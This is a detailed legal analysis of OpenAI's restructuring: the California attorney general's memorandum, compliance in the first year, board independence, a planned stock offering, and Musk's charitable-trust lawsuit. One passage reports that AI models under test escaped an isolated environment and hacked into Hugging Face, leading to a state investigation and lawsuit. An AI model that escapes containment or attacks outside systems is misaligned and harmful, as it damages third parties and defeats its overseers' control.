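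This is hard to reconcile with the argument that control is part of OpenAI's purpose, because if it were, the board could not simply decide to surrender it. But paragraph 2 only specifies who makes the decision, which doesn't make every decision lawful. The directors would still owe a duty to the mission, and in Delaware a critic could also argue that giving up control would be the "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals that *Oberly* forbids.

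Under paragraph 3, the mission in the nonprofit's certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". Lawyers normally use "as of" to mark a date, so OpenAI could argue that it promised only to have the same mission on the day the deal closed. Delaware's press release is firmer because it describes a mission that "will remain in place after the recapitalization", but it gives no duration.

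The board could plausibly rewrite the nonprofit's mission again, since it already did so in 2020. It might not have to warn Bonta under paragraph 19, which covers changes to the PBC's mission but does not mention the nonprofit's. OpenAI's best reply is that the two missions must be identical, so changing the nonprofit's would require changing the PBC's and giving notice. This reply works only if the missions must stay identical after closing, which the memorandum implies but does not explicitly state.

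Paragraph 19 requires at least 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a significant reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count unless it contains all the material facts. The attorney general may hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. He cannot veto the change, so if he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it.

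That list omits some important decisions. The nonprofit could sell its ordinary stock, now its main financial asset, without giving notice under the memorandum. This gap could matter in practice, because OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not clarified whether its contribution would be new shares or existing ones, possibly including the nonprofit's. If the nonprofit alone gave up shares, it would be paying for a benefit that every stockholder enjoyed. The list also does not clearly cover an amendment that weakened the mission-only rule for safety decisions but left the mission unchanged, though such an amendment would need the nonprofit's approval and might breach another paragraph.

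The same people would make most of these decisions for both organizations. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training to ensure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is correct for the nonprofit but oversimplifies their duty at the PBC, where they must also weigh stockholders' interests in most decisions. The PBC's chief compliance officer, an employee of the company these directors oversee, helps to provide the training.

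### How a non-objection differs from a court's approval

A judge who allows equitable deviation or cy-près must decide what the charity's purpose is and whether circumstances justify the change. Judge Ott heard evidence about the Barnes Foundation's finances, had the trustees look for alternatives and explained his conclusions publicly. Bonta's memorandum contains no comparable findings and does not address whether the profit caps prevented OpenAI from raising money or whether a smaller change would have been enough.

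Bonta promised only that he "shall not object". His promise depended on the nonprofit's board approving the deal, on OpenAI having omitted no material facts, and on no important change in its business making its information out of date. He also reserved all his rights. If he later learned that OpenAI had withheld something significant, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him, which is normally much easier than reopening a court's judgment.

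Under paragraph 23, the memorandum also does not determine either party's rights "with respect to any other transaction or litigation concerning any subject". The 2019 transfer to the capped-profit company was another transaction, so California has not given up whatever claims it had about that transfer. The memorandum does not decide claims brought by anyone else either. OpenAI can cite it as evidence that a regulator examined the 2025 deal and let it proceed, but not as a ruling that the deal was lawful.

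Jennings's decision may carry more weight, because Delaware's Supreme Court has written that an attorney general who leaves a conflicted transaction unchallenged in effect ratifies it. But she did not rule out future action, telling the Financial Times after the deal closed that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as quoted in Not For Private Gain.

The attorneys general had good reasons to negotiate. A Delaware court might have deferred to OpenAI's board and left them with nothing. A judge might also have been reluctant to order quarterly meetings with executives or to write rules for a safety committee. OpenAI can also point out that the attorneys general had seen confidential documents that its critics had not.

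The disadvantage is that nobody tested OpenAI's case in public. No opponent could question Moelis about its assumptions or ask OpenAI's bankers which investors had refused to accept a cap. In the Girard College case, the trustees had the attorney general's support at trial and still lost. An attorney general can reasonably consent to a change that a court would reject after hearing both sides.

The memorandum is enforceable, though. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement does not expire unless both sides end it in writing. But the nonprofit is the only OpenAI party to it, even though many of the promises concern what the PBC will do. If the PBC failed to publish a report, the attorney general would probably have to proceed against the nonprofit for not making the PBC comply. The memorandum also sets no penalties. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an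 operating company in OpenAI's for-profit arm, signed it for the nonprofit. That may be routine in a corporate group, but it shows that the nonprofit relies on the company it is supposed to control.

### Compliance in the first year

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It confirmed that OpenAI had complied with five and presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It found no definite violations, but rated three commitments as potentially breached, one as partly met and one as uncertain. The other two were not yet due.

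The clearest evidence that the safety committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He also said nobody had pushed back. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it had. But he did not explain what prompted the delays or how long they lasted, and some or all of them may have happened before the restructuring.

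In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain considers this a reason to doubt that the PBC was putting the mission first in its safety decisions, as the agreements require, but could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. The incident alone does not prove a breach, since directors who thought only about the mission could still make a mistake or not know what their engineers knew.

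The committee may lack the capacity to find out. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and still had no chief executive that September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was "a grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is strange given that the nonprofit's safety committee can overrule the PBC, though he was answering a question about who does safety research.

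Under paragraph 13, the PBC must provide the staff, research and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what it needs if the two disagree. If the committee appears to have no staff, probably either the board has not asked for any or OpenAI has not disclosed them. A board made up mostly of PBC directors has less reason to ask for staff than an independent one would.

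OpenAI's written safety policy was also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025, before the restructuring. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, it still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release, although OpenAI had said it would revise the document. An employee who relied on the policy would not learn that the committee had this power, though the omission does not remove it.

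Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met the requirement for a second director who does not also serve on the PBC's board, about seven weeks before the October deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the safety committee and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He remains an adviser at the federal government's center for AI standards, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI.

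Read literally, California's condition may have required something slightly different from Christiano's appointment. Paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP director" to be serving only on the nonprofit's board within a year. If "current" refers to the date of the memorandum, a director in office in October 2025 should have left the PBC's board. That would have reduced the overlap more than adding a new person did. Delaware's press release requires only that the nonprofit have two directors who are not on the PBC's board, and it now does. Christiano's appointment serves the purpose of both conditions, and his background in safety probably makes him a more useful overseer than an existing director who gave up a PBC seat.

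It is harder to say whether most PBC directors are independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, which excludes only Altman, but the PBC's own board decides whether any other relationship could compromise a director's judgment. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten on the nonprofit's board before Christiano joined. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned stakes in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. OpenAI may well have good reason to use these suppliers, but the board's judgment of its own members' independence offers little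 reassurance.

The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not done so by September 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by early December, more than a month after the first anniversary of the restructuring. The memorandum gives no date for the first report, so OpenAI could say that it needed to wait a full year, though that excuse will become less convincing with time. The report is the only condition designed mainly to inform the public, whom the nonprofit exists to benefit.

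So far, California has responded to the Hugging Face incident through its ordinary business laws. In October, Bonta disclosed that he had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). On November 16 he sued. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety, and that he wants it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

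These claims do not depend on OpenAI's charitable status, and the attorney general can bring them without going through the nonprofit. But one of his accusations bears on the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised to give his office "timely information about its operations". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation and answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If a court agreed with Bonta, the finding would cast doubt on oversight that relies heavily on what OpenAI tells him.

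### What a stock offering would do to control

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman said a public listing was "the most likely path" for the company. OpenAI filed preliminary papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission the following June, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August, its chief financial officer told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

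A public offering would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because investors would buy ordinary stock and the Class N stock would keep the sole right to appoint directors. Under paragraph 7, the PBC would also need the nonprofit's written approval to create new kinds of stock that vote for directors, or to change its certificate in a way that singled out the Class N stock for harm. Even if bankers told OpenAI that investors would pay more without these arrangements, it could not weaken them without the agreement of the nonprofit's board and 21 days' notice to Bonta.

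Dilution is the more immediate effect. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. Not For Private Gain estimates that, if all of that came from new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26 percent to 22.3 percent, although its value rose to about $190 billion. A smaller stake makes it easier for the other stockholders to remove a PBC director over the nonprofit's opposition, though the nonprofit would still choose the replacement. At closing, removal required the votes of about 90 percent of the shares the nonprofit didn't hold. With the nonprofit's stake at 22.3 percent, it would require about 86 percent, and if an offering and later share issues reduced the stake to 10 percent, it would require 74 percent.

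A listing would also let many more people sue over the PBC's public benefit. To sue now, stockholders must together own 2 percent of the company, a stake worth about $17 billion at the March valuation. After a listing, $2 million worth of stock would be enough. Some stockholders might sue to defend the mission, while others might complain that the directors were giving it too much weight. Both groups could base their arguments on the directors' duty to balance.

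Investors may see the nonprofit's powers as a risk. Fortune's commentary argues that the commission should pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI discloses how those powers could affect stockholders. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that ten state attorneys general have asked the commission to look into Altman's business dealings before an offering. More disclosure would also help the public. A prospectus would probably have to describe the Class N stock and the nonprofit's warrant in detail, and it might explain which decisions OpenAI regards as matters of safety and security.

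The Class N stock also protects whoever controls the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid, and that companies often use such rights to entrench their founders. In a listed company, the stock could let the nonprofit's directors resist investors who wanted to put profit ahead of the mission, or let directors who cared mainly about the company keep their seats. The safety committee's approval right is in a separate contract and does not depend on who owns the stock. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right will survive the offering.

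## Why the Musk lawsuit left the question undecided

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had breached it. After a trial in spring 2026, the jury decided only that he had sued too late. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled whether OpenAI had changed its purpose, because Musk's claim was about the terms of his own gifts, not the purpose stated in the nonprofit's certificate.

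### What Musk had to prove

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied California law, under which a charitable trust needs a settlor who intended to create it, some property and a charitable purpose. Musk said he had given money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit, and he had to show that he had attached those terms. Under the Third Restatement, money given for a hospital's general purposes is an outright gift, while money given for its medical research creates a trust. The rule in the Pioneer Society case might have put Musk's donations in trust for the certificate's purposes even without those terms, but he wanted to enforce his own terms.

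Court documents give two figures for Musk's donations. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers wrote of an undisputed "$44+ million", but in January 2026, with more evidence before her, she put the total at approximately $38 million. The later figure is better supported. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* shows that the total included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent.

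Musk had no gift agreement. Judge Gonzalez Rogers noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that Musk relied on emails and social media posts. In June 2015, Altman described a plan for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." The exchange suggests a shared understanding but doesn't read much like a condition. Musk was far more explicit in September 2017, when he told his co-founders to either leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

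According to OpenAI, Musk had given most of the money by the time of the 2017 emails. A donor cannot normally add a condition to a gift after making it, so the emails would help him mainly with the rent he kept paying until September 2020, including just under $10 million after he left the board.

The other evidence was mixed. Musk had himself proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". But in November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because it would be a lie if they were running a for-profit three months later. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, because he couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort in order to build a closed one. Brockman's notes are damaging on the question of honesty, but they are weaker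 evidence of what Musk's earlier gifts required.

The parties also disagreed about how much property a trust would cover. OpenAI argued that it had spent Musk's donations years ago. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to them, about 3,500 times what Musk had given. Gonzalez Rogers never had to choose between these positions.

### Whether a donor may sue

Donors traditionally cannot enforce a charity's purpose. The Second Restatement expressly excludes the settlor and the settlor's heirs from the people who may sue, and leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general. The attorney general can, however, make a private person a "relator", who can then sue on the state's behalf. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, denied Musk's request for this status in April 2025.

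Musk therefore had to sue in his own right, which he could do for only some of his claims. He had also accused OpenAI's directors of self-dealing. California's self-dealing statute lets the attorney general, relators, and a charity's current directors, officers and members sue, but Musk had left the board in 2018. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the self-dealing claim in March 2025, before Bonta had answered Musk.

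Gonzalez Rogers let the trust claim continue because she accepted that a settlor may sue. In *Holt*, the osteopathic college case, the California Supreme Court had allowed minority trustees to supplement the attorney general's efforts. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had endowed at UCLA. The Third Restatement later listed settlors among those who may enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI objected that California had never adopted that provision, but she answered that the state's courts follow the Restatements as they develop.

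OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not paid it directly, but had given through another nonprofit, YC.org, and through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at an organization such as Fidelity or Vanguard, which legally owns the money once the donor contributes it. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could still sue because he had kept the right to advise the funds and had used it to send the money to OpenAI. She wrote that a contrary rule would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

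These rulings help donors, but they are one federal judge's reading of state law, which California's courts don't have to follow. They also left the main dispute open. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk "the settlor of the trust" when she discussed standing, but she must have been assuming that a trust existed, because in the same order she found a genuine dispute about whether he had attached any terms to his gifts.

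In a footnote to her order, available on FindLaw, the judge also rejected OpenAI's argument that its Delaware incorporation kept California's charity statute from applying. She cited *Lidow*, the whistleblower case, and noted that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and operated there. The critics who petitioned Bonta had reasoned in much the same way. But she was deciding only whether Musk could sue, not whether Delaware law let the board change the nonprofit's purpose.

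### Purpose and means in the judge's orders

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on Musk's request for an order blocking the conversion. She looked for OpenAI's purpose in its certificate, and quoted the 2015 wording about funding AI, benefiting the public, seeking to open source technology and avoiding private gain. If a transfer to a for-profit structure "risks any of these endeavors", she wrote, the public would benefit from an injunction. She treated open source as equal to public benefit, without considering whether one was a means to the other. She did not mention the 2020 amendment.

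But she was discussing what would follow if a trust existed, and she refused the injunction because she thought the question of whether one existed could go either way. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), read her as saying that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

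In January 2026 OpenAI argued that Musk had created no trust because he gave money for its general purposes. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a donor's condition can create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust even though the hospital does research anyway, and she thought the same was true of a gift made on the condition that OpenAI remain open source and a nonprofit.

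The comparison is loose because the hospital's donor is paying for medical research itself, whereas nonprofit status is a legal form and open source is a way of releasing results. A court considering equitable deviation would have to decide whether either was only an administrative term. Gonzalez Rogers did not have to decide this, because a trustee can also be in breach for ignoring a binding instruction about how to pursue the trust's purpose. Neither of her orders mentions equitable deviation or cy-près.

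### New evidence about the restructurings

The lawsuit did bring out facts that bear on whether OpenAI changed its means or its purpose. In July 2019 the nonprofit and the capped-profit company signed an agreement that gave Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialize one of their models for a year and barred them from open-sourcing it during that time. Nine months later the board removed the open-source commitment from the certificate. This makes a commercial motive for the amendment more likely, although the old commitment applied only "when applicable".

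In February 2022 Altman shared plans with Microsoft for another restructuring. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", meaning the risk that a charity improperly enriches private people. So OpenAI was considering ending nonprofit control almost three years before it published the December 2024 plan, and at least one of its reasons was unrelated to investors refusing to accept caps.

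An OpenAI witness also testified that the capped-profit company's cap was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would be better off with stock in a company worth $500 billion only if the total cap exceeded $370 billion. A cap close to $250 billion would be well below that threshold, but the witness gave only a minimum. The order also confirms press reports that the caps were rising, at least for Microsoft, whose $60 billion cap on its 2023 investment was to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025.

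### The verdict

By the time of the trial, Musk's case had narrowed to two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind her. She also excluded most evidence about AI safety, so the jurors heard little about whether OpenAI's structure made its technology safer or more dangerous.

Musk had three years to bring the trust claim, so the claim was too late if he discovered the alleged breach, or should have discovered it, before August 2021. He said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent Musk proposed terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. It also pointed to Musk's public statement in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially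 captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had not told him how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had transferred substantially all of its intellectual property.

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. They deliberated for less than two hours and never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the breach. She told the parties she would issue a short written ruling, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

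The jury made no finding on whether a trust existed or whether anyone had breached it, as Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive rather than technical, and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". He was right that the jurors had rejected Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing.

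The three-year limit starts only when the person suing discovers the breach or should have discovered it, so secrecy can give a donor more time to sue. Musk therefore exaggerated when he called the ruling a "free license to loot charities", in a post quoted in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026). The jury's finding was also about what Musk knew, so it does not show that an attorney general would be too late.

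### Suing for breach and asking for permission

A charity that petitions for equitable deviation or cy-près asks a court for permission before it acts. If the trustees of the school with the flooded campus petition to move, the court may have to decide whether the site was part of the founder's purpose or a means to it. If they move without asking and a donor sues, the donor has to prove that the gift required the school to stay and that the trustees left. The court could find a breach without deciding whether the site was part of the purpose.

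A petition would also have moved the burden of proof from Musk to OpenAI. Musk had to prove what he and his co-founders had agreed in 2015, so the lack of a written agreement hurt his case. OpenAI would have had to prove that its old structure was hindering its purpose, and its silence about which investors had refused to accept caps would have hurt its case. A court also could not have resolved a petition by finding that Musk had waited too long.

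Musk's lawsuit and a petition for deviation or cy-près also lead to different remedies. Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from leadership, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026), and to have about $150 billion in damages go to the nonprofit. A court that grants a petition changes the terms the charity must follow from then on. If Musk had won, OpenAI might have filed one, asking to be released from the terms he had just enforced.

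### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on May 26 that his lawyers were preparing the appeal, but it is unclear whether they have filed it. They may have had to wait, because a losing party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has dealt with the whole case, unless the judge allows it. Gonzalez Rogers had left Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for a second phase.

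She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the verdict depended on a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he could identify a legal mistake, such as a wrong instruction about when the three years began. If he succeeded, the Ninth Circuit would probably send the case back for a decision on whether his gifts created a trust and whether OpenAI's leaders breached it. OpenAI could ask the appeals court to uphold the dismissal on the different ground that a donor like Musk had no right to sue.
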